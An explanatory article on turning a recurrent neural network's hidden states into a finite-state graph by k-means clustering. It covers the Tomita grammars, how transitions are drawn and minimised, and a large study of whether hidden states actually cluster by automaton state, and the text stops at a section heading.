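# Turning a recurrent network's hidden states into a state graph by clustering, and choosing the number of clusters

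## Why draw a recurrent network as a graph of states?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Anything the network will later use about earlier symbols must be stored in this vector. Since about 1990, researchers have tried to make trained RNNs understandable by collecting their hidden states, grouping nearby ones, and drawing the groups as nodes of a graph whose arrows are labeled with input symbols. If the graph is accurate, it replaces a thousand or more opaque weights with a small finite-state machine that a person can follow by hand. The usual grouping method is k-means clustering, which requires the analyst to choose the number of groups, k, in advance. Training the network doesn't determine k, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from having to choose it.

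### The network and its hidden state

At step t the network combines the previous hidden state with the next symbol:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The network applies the same function f at every step, and the weights of f are fixed after training. The starting vector $h_0$ is also fixed, so each string leads to exactly one hidden state. For example, the network reaches the hidden state for 1001 by applying f four times. The hidden state summarizes the prefix (the part of the string read so far), because the prefix can affect later outputs only through it. An output unit turns the hidden state into either an "accept" or "reject" decision for the string or a prediction of the next symbol.

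Families of recurrent network differ in their f. The simple or Elman network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1988, takes a weighted sum of the old hidden values, adds a weighted sum of the inputs, and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A second-order network multiplies the two instead:

$$h_i^{t+1} = g\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, h_j^t\, x_k^t\Big)$$

where g is again the squashing function. With one input unit per symbol, and only the current symbol's unit switched on, all but one value of k drops out of the sum. Each symbol thus selects its own weight matrix, which is already close to a table saying "from this state, on this symbol, go there". Gated networks, chiefly the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), compute extra numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old vector survives and how much new material replaces it. An LSTM carries two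 vectors, a hidden state and a cell state, so anyone who clusters its states has to say whether the cell state is included.

The type of recurrent network affects the automaton extracted from it. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) compared several types on the same small languages. On the most complex of these, only second-order networks and the closely related multiplicative-integration RNN yielded correct automata.

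### Automata and the languages they accept

People hope to find a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has an alphabet, a finite set of states, one start state, a set of accepting states, and exactly one arrow out of each state for each symbol. A run on a string begins at the start state and follows one arrow per symbol. The DFA accepts the string if the run ends in an accepting state.

The standard example is the rule "no three 0s in a row", over strings of 0s and 1s. Four states are enough:

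| State | What it records | On 0, go to | On 1, go to | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | no 0 at the end of the prefix | B | A | yes |
| B | one 0 at the end | C | A | yes |
| C | two 0s at the end | D | A | yes |
| D | 000 has occurred somewhere | D | D | no |

*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) lists 10010 as a string that obeys the rule and 100010 as one that breaks it. On the first string, the automaton starts in state A, moves through A, B, C, A and B, and accepts. On the second, it reaches state D at the fourth symbol and can't leave.

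A regular language is a set of strings that some DFA accepts exactly. Context-free languages form a larger class whose rules allow nesting, as in balanced brackets. To check a closing bracket, a recogniser has to track how many brackets are still open. That number has no limit, so a finite set of states is not enough, and the recogniser needs something like a stack. Recurrent networks are not limited to regular languages. *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) pointed out that second-order networks can learn languages that no finite automaton accepts exactly.

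"No three 0s in a row" is the fourth of seven small regular languages that Tomita proposed in 1982 and the field has used as its test set ever since.

| Tomita grammar | Strings it accepts | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
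| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any block may be empty) | 5 |

(The last column comes from working out each automaton by hand, counting the state from which no string can recover. Some papers say "three to six", which can't be right for grammar 1.)

These languages are small but differ in difficulty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that grammars 1, 2 and 7 accept very few strings, whereas grammar 5 accepts exactly half of all strings of any even length. Changing any one digit of an even-length string changes whether grammar 5 accepts it. The study used networks with about 1,220 parameters for most of the grammars and about 30,100 for grammar 5, whose automaton has four states.

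The test set is appealing because the right answer is known. Real data may have no true automaton to compare against, in which case a poor result could come from the network, the extraction method or the question. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) still used the Tomita grammars, alongside Dyck languages, which are languages of balanced brackets.

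### When two states are the same state

The smallest automaton for grammar 4 has four states because prefixes fall into four groups under that grammar. Two prefixes u and v belong to the same group if, for every continuation z, the strings uz and vz are both accepted or both rejected. For example, 1 and 0101 belong to the same group because neither ends in a 0 and neither contains 000. The automaton accepts both 0 and 00, but they belong to different groups because adding another 0 turns the first into 00, which it accepts, and the second into 000, which it rejects.

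This relation sorts all prefixes into classes. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that the number of classes is finite exactly when the language is regular, and that it then equals the number of states in the smallest DFA. The four states of grammar 4 are therefore a property of the language and don't depend on how anyone draws it. A larger DFA for the same language contains states that no future input can distinguish, and merging them (minimisation) always produces the same smallest DFA, apart from the names of the states.

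The definition applies directly to a network. Two hidden states are equivalent if every continuation, fed in from either one, produces the same outputs. Each node in the graph should represent a set of equivalent states. But nobody can try every continuation, so in practice researchers group hidden states by the distance between their vectors. Distance is only a proxy for equivalence, because a network may place equivalent states far apart, and states that are very close together may still lead to different outputs.

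### From grouped vectors to whole automata

The idea that hidden states might correspond to automaton states came from an experiment by Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*. They trained an Elman network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar that Arthur Reber had used in 1967. Every letter occurs at two places in this grammar, with different successors at each, so the current letter alone doesn't determine which letters may follow.

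After 60,000 training strings, the network appeared to be perfect. When tested on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical, it accepted all the grammatical ones and rejected the rest. It also handled grammatical strings more than 100 letters long, although no training string had more than 30.

Then they recorded the hidden vectors and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which builds a tree by joining the most similar vectors first. The vectors grouped by node of the grammar, regardless of which letter had just arrived.

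Two details in the same paper complicate this. Within each group, the vectors split further according to the path that had led to the node, whereas a state in a textbook automaton doesn't record how it was reached. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) had already reported information about the whole path in the hidden layer. The more serious complication is that the groups matched the grammar neatly only when the network had barely enough hidden units for the task. With more units, a network could pass the same acceptance tests without its vectors clearly grouping by node.

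The leftover path information can even be useful. In another experiment, Cleeremans and colleagues limited the strings to eight letters and trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 of the 43 legal strings. Either of two letters may follow TSSXXV, but only one of them may follow TSSSXXV, which is one letter longer and so closer to the length limit. The network got both cases right through small differences in activation. A clustering coarse enough to merge the two hidden vectors would have erased a distinction that the network was using.

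A tree of similar vectors has no arrows, though, and without arrows there is no machine to run. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, took that step and extracted complete automata. (Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, demonstrated another extraction method in the same period.)

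The procedure of Giles and colleagues can be done on paper for a tiny network. Each hidden unit has a value between 0 and 1. They divide that range into q equal bins, which splits the space of hidden states into boxes. The box containing the starting vector is the first state. From each state, they feed in a 0 and, separately, a 1, and draw an arrow to the box where each new vector lands. If that box is new, it becomes a state, and the first vector to land in it represents the whole box from then on. The search ends when every state has an arrow for every symbol. A state is accepting if the network's output unit is above 0.5 there. Minimisation then merges equivalent states.

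In a companion paper, *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues tried this on a language whose rule they had not looked at. A program generated a random ten-state automaton, and they trained four second-order networks, two with six hidden units and two with ten, on its first 1,000 strings. Three of the four learned the training set. One ten-unit network gave a ten-state automaton at q = 2, and the successful six-unit network gave the same one at q = 2, 3 and 4. They correctly guessed that this recurring automaton was the original. The automata from other settings of q all differed from one another and usually had more than 100 states.

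### Why clustering replaced the bins

With N hidden units and q bins per unit, there are $q^N$ boxes. Four units with two bins each give 16 boxes, but thirty units give $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion. With three bins each, thirty units give roughly 200 trillion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, identify this exponential growth as the method's drawback.

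The figure is an upper bound. The search visits only boxes that the network actually enters, and both Giles and colleagues and Omlin and Giles note that these are usually far fewer. But the grid has a second weakness, which the pruned search doesn't fix, because its walls are in the same places wherever the hidden states lie. Suppose a tight cluster of vectors is centered near 0.5 on ten of the units. With q = 2, a wall runs through the cluster on each of those ten axes, so nearly identical vectors can scatter over as many as $2^{10}$ = 1,024 boxes. Raising q moves the walls but also adds more of them everywhere else.

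Clustering groups the hidden-state vectors according to where they lie. K-means, whose use for this purpose Wang and colleagues trace back to 1993, finds k centres among the collected vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one, so the number of groups is k regardless of how many units the network has. The analyst still has to choose a number, but it is now k instead of q.

### What the graph is for

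A state graph is appealing partly because people can follow it. Using the four-state table above, a reader can work out what happens to 0010001 without a computer and explain the result by noting that the automaton entered D at the sixth symbol.

A graph also permits checks that testing can't provide. Suppose someone needs to know that a string, once rejected, stays rejected whatever comes next. Testing the network on a million strings doesn't show what it will do on others. In the automaton for grammar 4, D is the only rejecting state and both of its arrows lead back to D, so a rejected string stays rejected however long it gets. Wang and colleagues mention credit scoring and medical diagnosis as areas where somebody may have to validate a model before using it.

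We can also compare the graph with an automaton for the rule the network was supposed to learn. We minimise both machines, pair their start states and follow the arrows in parallel. Either the two machines match throughout, or the first mismatch gives a string on which they disagree.

All of this describes the graph, and it applies to the network only as far as the two agree. In the random-grammar experiment, they disagreed on some strings. Giles and colleagues ran their trained networks on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols and found a small number of errors in each, usually under 1%, while the extracted ten-state automaton made none. They were understandably pleased, since they wanted the grammar and regarded the network as a tool for getting it. The result is less encouraging for a reader who wants to understand the network, because the graph gives the right answer on up to several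 hundred strings that the network gets wrong.

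## How is the graph built, step by step?

To build a state graph, an analyst needs a trained network, a set of strings and a number of clusters, k. The analyst runs the strings through the network, stores the hidden states and groups them into k clusters with k-means. One cluster becomes the start state and some become accepting states. The analyst then draws an arrow out of each cluster for each symbol and merges equivalent clusters. *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) described this procedure, and later work has kept its outline but changed how the arrows are drawn.

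Zeng and colleagues trained second-order networks with four or five hidden units on five small languages. Four were Tomita grammars 1, 4, 5 and 7. The fifth described a vending machine that takes nickels, dimes and quarters and accepts once the coins add up to the price of a candy bar. The smallest automata for these languages have between two and seven states. Each training set had 100 to 300 random strings, with a maximum length between 10 and 20, and the networks learned them in fewer than 500 passes.

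### Storing the hidden states

After training, the weights stay fixed. The analyst feeds in each string and saves the hidden state after every symbol, because each prefix is itself a string the network has read. In one run on grammar 4, Zeng and colleagues used 100 strings with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 15, which gives about 800 vectors of four numbers each.

A state that no string reaches can't appear in the graph, so the choice of strings matters. Zeng and colleagues reused their training strings. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) used k-means as a baseline and collected hidden states from new ten-symbol strings, about half from the language and half random. Purely random strings would include very few long accepted prefixes for grammar 1, since only one ten-symbol string in 1,024 is all 1s.

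An LSTM's next hidden state depends on its cell state as well as its current hidden state, so the hidden state alone doesn't determine what the network will do next. But cell values can grow well beyond the range of the hidden values, and if the two vectors are joined without rescaling, the cell state may dominate the distances that k-means uses.

### Running k-means

K-means tries to place k points, the centroids, so that the stored vectors lie close to them. If the clusters are $C_1, \dots, C_k$ and $\mu_j$ is the mean of the vectors in $C_j$, the algorithm tries to minimise

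$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{h \in C_j} \lVert h - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

which is the total squared distance from each vector to the centroid of its cluster.

K-means starts from k provisional centroids and alternates between two steps. It first assigns every vector to the nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the mean of the vectors assigned to it. Neither step can increase J, the total squared distance from the vectors to their assigned centroids, because the first step gives each vector its closest centroid and the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to a set of vectors. There are only finitely many ways to divide the vectors into k groups, so the loop eventually stops when the division no longer changes.

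This division may be a bad one. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit and the stored values are 0.10, 0.12, 0.50, 0.52, 0.90 and 0.92. With k = 3, the best division is three pairs of neighboring values, which gives J = 0.0006. But if the starting centroids are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.50, the last four values all go to the third centroid. It moves to 0.71, and the algorithm stops there with J = 0.1604. Two groups that may well be different states then share a cluster.

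The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J. K-means++, which David Arthur and Sergei Vassilvitskii introduced in 2007, chooses better starting points. It picks the first centroid at random from the stored vectors, then each further one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already picked. In the example, if the first pick is 0.10, K-means++ lowers the chance that the second is 0.12 from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 4,000.

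K-means doesn't use the network's outputs or what happens on the next symbol, so it tends to keep a tight group of vectors together even if the network accepts half of them and rejects the other half. It also gives more weight to states that the strings visit often. Each visit adds a term to J, so k-means may split a state with 500 visits in two while leaving one with five visits attached to its neighbour.

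### Naming the start and accepting states

The start state is the cluster that contains the starting vector $h_0$. Merrill and Tsilivis feed their networks a marker for the beginning of the string and use the cluster that contains the resulting hidden state as the start state.

The network's output determines which states are accepting. Zeng and colleagues trained one of the hidden units to be close to 1 at the end of a legal string and close to 0 otherwise, so the centroid's value for that unit gives the label. Merrill and Tsilivis label each cluster by a majority vote of its members. If the vote is 60 to 40, the cluster mixes accepted and rejected prefixes, and the label is wrong for 40% of them.

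The votes should come from the network's outputs, not from the correct answers, because the graph is supposed to describe the network. The two are the same only if the network makes no mistakes (Merrill and Tsilivis's networks had reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings). Some networks, such as those Wang and colleagues trained, read a special end-of-string symbol before they give a decision. For these networks, the output that matters for a cluster is the one that follows the end symbol.

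### Two ways to draw the arrows

Each cluster now needs one arrow for each symbol, so with two symbols and k = 20 there are 40 arrows to draw.

For each cluster, Zeng and colleagues set the network's hidden units to the centroid's values, fed in a 0, calculated the next hidden state and drew an arrow to the cluster with the nearest centroid. They then reset the hidden units to the same starting centroid and repeated the process with a 1. This always gives exactly one arrow per cluster and symbol, so the result is a complete DFA however the network behaves.

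This rule is weak because it tests only each cluster's centroid, an average that the network may never have produced. If a cluster consists of two separate clumps, its centroid lies in the empty space between them. Because f is nonlinear, the state that follows the centroid is also generally not the average of the states that follow the members. A third of the members might move to a different cluster than the centroid does when the input is 0, and the analyst would not find out.

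The grid method that Omlin and Giles used has a similar weakness. It tests the first hidden state to land in each box, which is at least a state the network reaches. They point out that a different search order can therefore produce a different automaton, though minimisation generally makes the difference unimportant.

The analyst must also be able to set the network's whole state by hand, which for an LSTM requires a centroid for the cell state as well as the hidden state.

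In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues instead used a recorded sequence of hidden states. They had trained an Elman network to predict the next word category in a school reader and had stored 642 hidden states in order. They did not need to restart the network, because the record showed which state followed which. They replaced each hidden state with its cluster number and counted the transitions.

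If $n_{ij}(a)$ is the number of recorded moves from cluster i to cluster j on symbol a, the arrow from i on a goes to

$$\delta(i,a) = \arg\max_j \, n_{ij}(a)$$

that is, to the most frequent destination. The other moves are dropped. Wang and colleagues adopted this rule, and Merrill and Tsilivis use the same majority vote.

The counts include every stored vector, and they show where members of the same cluster move to different clusters on the same symbol. The finished graph doesn't show these differences, so an arrow based on 51 of 100 moves looks the same as one based on all 100. Even small minorities can add up on long strings. If each step independently had a 3% chance of going to a minority destination, a 20-symbol string would have a 46% chance of including at least one such move.

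Counting can also leave arrows missing, because some symbols may never follow some clusters in the record. Schellhammer and colleagues had ten word categories (counting the sentence boundary as one), so their ten-cluster automaton could have had 100 arrows, but it had 45. When a needed arrow was missing, they sent the automaton to a "rescue" state, by default the state whose preceding words came earliest in the sentence on average.

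Dropping minority moves seems to have put their automata in different clusters from the network at some steps. They tested each automaton on the same text they had used to count the moves, so it had an arrow for every combination of cluster and symbol that the network had gone through. Yet for between 0.5% and 4.2% of the moves, depending on k, the automaton had no arrow to follow. This can happen only if the automaton is in a different cluster from the network, probably because the network had made a minority move at an earlier step and the automaton had followed the majority.

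### When the graph matches the network exactly

The arrows lose nothing if all the hidden states in a cluster move together. To make this precise, let H be the set of all hidden states that the network can reach from $h_0$ on strings of any length, and let o(h) be the network's decision at h. A division of H into cells is a consistent partition if, for any two hidden states h and h′ in the same cell:

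1. o(h) = o(h′), so the network gives the same output at both;
2. for every symbol a, f(h, a) and f(h′, a) lie in the same cell.

K-means gives a division of H, even though it sees only a sample, because every vector has a nearest centroid.

If the division is consistent, the graph has one node per cell and starts at the cell of $h_0$. For each symbol, an arrow leads from each cell to the one cell that all its members move into. Before the network reads any symbol, the graph is at the cell that contains the network's hidden state. If this is true after some string u, condition 2 makes it true after u followed by any symbol a. It is therefore true after every string, so by condition 1 the graph and the network always give the same answer.

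Consistency is also necessary for the graph to follow the network step by step. Suppose the graph is always at the cell that contains the network's hidden state, and always gives the network's answer. Take two strings that lead the network to hidden states in the same cell. Both strings bring the graph to the same node. That node has one label, so the network's outputs at the two hidden states agree. It also has one arrow for each symbol, so reading the same symbol must move both hidden states into the same cell.

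A graph can give the right answers without following the network in this way if the clusters it uses in place of each other happen to be equivalent. But a finite graph can match the network on all strings only if H has a consistent partition with finitely many cells. If such a graph exists, the network's language is regular, and grouping equivalent hidden states gives the partition, though k-means may not find it.

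If the partition is consistent, every recorded move from a cluster on a given symbol leads to the same cluster, so counting gives the correct arrow whenever there is at least one move to count. The centroid rule can still give the wrong arrow, because the centroid usually isn't in H and the definition of consistency doesn't cover where it goes.

H may be infinite, so nobody can check every member. A single minority move in the counts is enough to prove that a clustering is inconsistent, but finding none doesn't prove it consistent, because a string outside the sample might produce the first exception. When k is too small, two states with different successors end up in one cluster. This also breaks condition 2, and Wang and colleagues note that it makes the network look nondeterministic when it isn't.

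### An invented example: grammar 4 with six clusters

The example below uses made-up numbers for the rule "no 000 anywhere". Suppose an analyst has set k = 6, the network gives the same output throughout each cluster, and the record contains 100 moves for each pair of cluster and symbol.

| Cluster | Prefixes it mostly contains | Output | Moves on 0 | Moves on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | no 000, and no 0 in the last two symbols | accept | 100 to 3 | 100 to 1 |
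| 2 | no 000, ending in 01 | accept | 100 to 3 | 100 to 1 |
| 3 | no 000, ending in a single 0 | accept | 100 to 4 | 95 to 2, 5 to 1 |
| 4 | no 000, ending in 00 | accept | 97 to 5, 3 to 4 | 100 to 2 |
| 5 | 000 has occurred, last symbol 0 | reject | 100 to 5 | 100 to 6 |
| 6 | 000 has occurred, last symbol 1 | reject | 100 to 5 | 100 to 6 |

The network has split two of the four true states according to the most recent symbols. Clusters 1 and 2 are both state A from the four-state table in the previous section, and clusters 5 and 6 are both state D.

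The majority rule keeps the larger number wherever there are two. This gives a complete DFA with six states and twelve arrows. On the string 10010, the DFA goes through clusters 1, 1, 3, 4, 2 and 3, and accepts. On 100010, it reaches cluster 5 at the fourth symbol, then moves to 6 and back to 5, and rejects.

The next step is to minimise the graph, for which Zeng and colleagues used Edward Moore's method. It first separates accepting states from rejecting ones. In each later round, it splits up two states in the same group if their arrows for any symbol lead to different groups, and otherwise keeps them together.

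| Round | Groups | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} | different outputs |
| 1 | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6} | on 0, cluster 4 goes to a rejecting state and the others don't |
| 2 | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5, 6} | on 0, cluster 3 goes to 4, while 1 and 2 go to 3 |
| 3 | no change | 1 and 2 have the same arrows, and so do 5 and 6 |

Each round allows the continuation to be one symbol longer. Cluster 4 splits off in the first round because a single 0 leads from it to rejection. Cluster 3 splits off in the second because reaching rejection from it takes 00. Reaching rejection from either cluster 1 or cluster 2 takes 000, and no other continuation separates them, so they stay together. The method stops after a round that changes nothing, because no later round can change anything.

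The four groups are the states A, B, C and D, with the arrows that the grammar requires. (Merrill and Tsilivis list three states for this grammar because they treat D as "undefined" and don't count it.) The numbers in the example are invented, but a reduction from six states to four is realistic. Zeng and colleagues obtained the same reduction for grammar 4 with a modified network. Each of its hidden units could take only two values, so they could use the distinct vectors as states without k-means.

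The example has two sets of minority moves. Five moves from cluster 3 on a 1 went to cluster 1 instead of 2. They make the six-cluster partition inconsistent, but this is harmless because clusters 1 and 2 are equivalent and end up as the same state. The three moves from cluster 4 on a 0 that stayed in cluster 4 are real errors by the network, which still accepted after reading a third 0 in a row. The finished graph rejects those three prefixes.

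So the four-state machine describes grammar 4 perfectly but the network only imperfectly. The centroid rule would probably have given the same machine, since the centroid of cluster 4 is likely to behave as most of the cluster's members do. The analyst then wouldn't have had the count of three as a warning.

### What minimisation leaves unchanged

As Merrill and Tsilivis point out, minimisation doesn't change the graph's decision on any string, including strings outside the sample. It therefore can't repair a wrong arrow or label, and it merges surplus clusters only when their arrows and labels are correct enough to make them equivalent.

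The smallest DFA may also be larger than the textbook one. Wang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of at least three symbols, and the minimised automata they show have five states instead of four for grammar 4 and seven instead of five for grammar 7. They attribute the extra states to the minimum length, which had in effect become part of the rule.

Zeng and colleagues recovered machines equivalent to the minimal ones for their languages. They found the results more reliable with a large k, for example 20. Minimisation then had to reduce roughly twenty clusters to between two and seven states. They don't report success rates for different values of k. Merrill and Tsilivis also set k to 20, using Elman networks with 100 hidden units and the majority rule. They obtained the correct automaton for Tomita grammars 1 to 6, but on grammar 7 the extracted machine classified only about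 57% of test strings correctly, although the network was fully accurate.

As in the random-grammar experiment, the machines that Zeng and colleagues extracted match the grammars better than they match the networks. The networks made more and more mistakes on strings longer than those in training.

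## Do hidden states really fall into clusters that match states?

K-means divides any set of vectors into k clusters, even when no gaps separate them. The procedure in the previous section therefore produces a graph whether or not the network has anything like states. The graph describes the network only if hidden states with the same meaning for the task lie together, apart from those with other meanings. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption the clustering hypothesis. Researchers had relied on it since the early 1990s without testing it in any detail on modern networks, so Muškardin and colleagues tested it on 1,950 of them.

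They used 59 regular languages. Five came from earlier research, including Tomita grammars 3, 5 and 7 and a model of a messaging server. A program generated the other 54 as 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and 24 random Moore machines (automata that can give more than two outputs) with eight or twelve states. For each language, they trained LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of Elman network, training each of three sizes twice. Of these 1,416 networks, they kept the 1,350 with an accuracy of at least 80%. Another 600 networks learned 15 context-free languages. For LSTMs, they joined the cell state to the hidden state before clustering.

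### Scoring a clustering against the true automaton

Because the languages were artificial, Muškardin and colleagues knew the smallest automaton for each regular language. They ran the network and the automaton side by side on 2,000 strings and labeled every hidden state with the automaton's state at that moment. This gave about 10,000 different hidden-state vectors per network. They then clustered the vectors without using the labels and checked how much each cluster mixed vectors with different labels.

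Let $p_{jq}$ be the share of vectors in cluster j that have the label q, and let |Q| be the number of states in the automaton. The ambiguity of the cluster is the entropy of its labels:

$$\mathrm{amb}(j) = -\sum_{q} p_{jq}\,\log_{|Q|} p_{jq}$$

A label that doesn't occur in the cluster adds nothing to the sum. The base of the logarithm keeps the result between 0, when all the labels are the same, and 1, when every state is equally common in the cluster. Weighted ambiguity is the average over all clusters, with each cluster counting in proportion to its size. If $s_j$ is the share of all vectors that are in cluster j, then

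$$\mathrm{wamb} = \sum_{j} s_j\,\mathrm{amb}(j)$$

Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and k-means has divided 100 vectors into two clusters. The first contains 80 vectors, all from A, so its ambiguity is 0. The second contains 15 vectors from B and 5 from A. Its ambiguity is

$$-0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.81$$

and the weighted ambiguity is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.81, or about 0.16. Only 5 of the 100 vectors are in the wrong cluster, so the score is not an error rate. It also depends on the size of the automaton. With four states instead of two, the same two clusters would score 0.08, because the logarithm would have base 4.

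A score of 0 means no cluster mixes true states. If the network also makes no mistakes, the majority rule for drawing arrows gives a correct machine, at least for the clusters and symbols that the sample covers. All members of a cluster are in the same true state, so a given symbol moves them all to the same next state, and the cluster that receives the most of them belongs to that next state.

Weighted ambiguity doesn't penalize a clustering for splitting one true state over several clusters. Muškardin and colleagues wanted this because minimisation can merge the extra clusters. They rejected normalized mutual information, a more common measure, because it can rank a clustering that separates the states perfectly but has a few extra clusters below a smaller one that mixes states. But giving every vector its own cluster also scores a perfect 0, so the score means little without the number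 of clusters.

### The results for regular languages

In the table below, n is the number of states in the true automaton, and a clustering is perfect if its weighted ambiguity is 0. Logistic regression is a classifier, not a clustering method. It learns flat boundaries between classes, and here it was given the true label of every vector. Mean shift is a clustering method that doesn't take k as an input.

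| Method | Average number of groups | Perfect, out of 1,350 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, k = n | 8.5 | 49 | 4% |
| k-means, k = 2n | 16 | 209 | 15% |
| k-means, k = 4n | 33 | 432 | 32% |
| k-means, k = 6n | 50 | 629 | 47% |
| k-means, k = 8n | 67 | 783 | 58% |
| Logistic regression | 8 | 1,235 | 91% |
| Mean shift, smallest bandwidth | 391 | 1,331 | 99% |

The simplest version of the hypothesis, one cluster per true state, fails almost completely because networks tend to keep several separate groups of vectors for a single state. Even the count of 49 successes at k = n seems too high, because Muškardin and colleagues also report 42 perfect clusterings with k = n − 1. Since n − 1 clusters can't keep n states apart, the sample presumably never reached one of the states in those cases.

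There is no strong reason to expect one cluster per state. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes how to set the weights of an Elman network by hand so that it reproduces a given automaton. The hidden states of such a network form a dense cluster for each pair of state and symbol, so grammar 4, with four states and two symbols, gives eight clusters. The regular languages in the study have at most six symbols, so 8n clusters, where n is the number of states, would be enough for all of them if trained networks used the same layout.

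At k = 8n, the average weighted ambiguity is 0.018, compared with 0.395 at k = n. But the 783 perfect networks pull the average down, and the other 567 average about 0.043. In an automaton with eight states, a clustering gets that score if every cluster mixes vectors from two states, with about 2% from the less common one. The worst network scored 0.67, and an analyst who doesn't know the true automaton can't use the score to check whether a given network is one of the bad ones.

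Mean shift's near-perfect result is much less impressive given how many clusters it produced. To save computing time, Muškardin and colleagues ran it on a quarter of the sample, or about 2,500 vectors. It divided them into 391 clusters on average. The worst case was 1,448 clusters, with fewer than two vectors per cluster. They acknowledge that such a clustering hardly groups anything. Mean shift was still the only method to pass their statistical test of whether weighted ambiguity stays below 0.05 for 95% of networks. Logistic regression failed because a minority of networks had very high scores.

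Cluster quality also depended on the type of network. GRUs gave the cleanest clusters, and k-means with k = 8n clustered at least three quarters of them perfectly. Elman networks with ReLU units, whose values have no upper limit, gave the worst. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that tanh units do better because their values stay between −1 and 1, so hidden-state vectors may collect near these limits.

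### Linearly separable or clustered?

States are linearly separable if flat boundaries can separate each state's hidden vectors from those of the other states. Logistic regression found such boundaries for 1,235 networks. As Muškardin and colleagues point out, this doesn't imply that the vectors form clusters, because states can be separable without gaps between their vectors.

For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with values below 0.2 belonging to state A and the rest to state B. A boundary at 0.2 separates the states perfectly, but the values form no clusters. The best division into two groups cuts the line at 0.5, so the lower group is 40% A and 60% B. The best division into ten groups cuts the line every 0.1, including at 0.2, so the weighted ambiguity is 0.

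If states are separable, a fine enough division would score perfectly even if they don't form clusters, so a perfect score with a large k doesn't prove that clusters exist. The 783 perfect clusterings at k = 8n show that the vectors of different states don't mix much. They are weaker evidence for the clustering hypothesis, which claims that each state has its own compact group.

Clusters can also match states that a straight line can't separate. If the vectors form four tight groups at the corners of a square, and opposite corners belong to the same state, k-means with k = 4 gives clusters that each contain vectors from only one state. But no single straight line separates the two states.

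Joshua Michalenko and colleagues had already looked for linear boundaries in Elman networks in 2019. According to Muškardin and colleagues, Michalenko's team found linear functions that recover the automaton's state from the hidden state, but sometimes only after grouping several automaton states. Like setting k too small, grouping makes the machine nondeterministic if the grouped states have different successors. In the larger study, logistic regression usually separated the individual states without grouping.

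### The results for context-free languages

A machine for a context-free language has a stack as well as a finite set of control states, called locations. Muškardin and colleagues therefore had to decide what the clusters should match. They tried the location alone, the location with the stack height, and the location with the top stack symbol. They didn't use the full contents of the stack, because this would create so many labels that sorting the vectors by them would be too easy and the graph would be too large to be useful.

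All three choices of label gave poor results. With k = 8n, k-means was perfect for 10 of the 600 networks when the label was the location alone, and for 16 with each of the other two labels. Both counts are under 3%, compared with 58% for regular languages. The average weighted ambiguity was between 0.23 and 0.25. Logistic regression did little better, with at most 43 perfect results.

All 600 networks were more than 80% accurate, so they hadn't failed to learn their languages. The infinite number of states that a context-free language needs can't fully explain the failure either, because Muškardin and colleagues trained on strings of up to 15 symbols. At that length, the stack can't grow very high, and a finite number of combinations of location and stack height covers every case. The hidden states still didn't cluster by these combinations. The researchers suggest that natural language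 is probably harder still, but they had no true automaton to check against.

They also compared each network's weighted ambiguity with its accuracy. For regular languages the correlation was −0.80, so the more accurate networks tended to have cleaner clusters. Ambiguity also fell as accuracy rose during training in the three networks they followed. For context-free languages the correlation was −0.01.

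Part of the first correlation follows from how the score works. If a network confuses two states of the true automaton, it makes mistakes, and its vectors for the two states are also likely to overlap. The clustering then scores poorly even if it describes the network's own behavior well. The near-zero correlation is more informative. It suggests that high accuracy on a context-free language is no reason to expect clean clusters, although the accuracies of the context-free networks may have varied too little to show a relationship.

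### Clusters that merge on long strings

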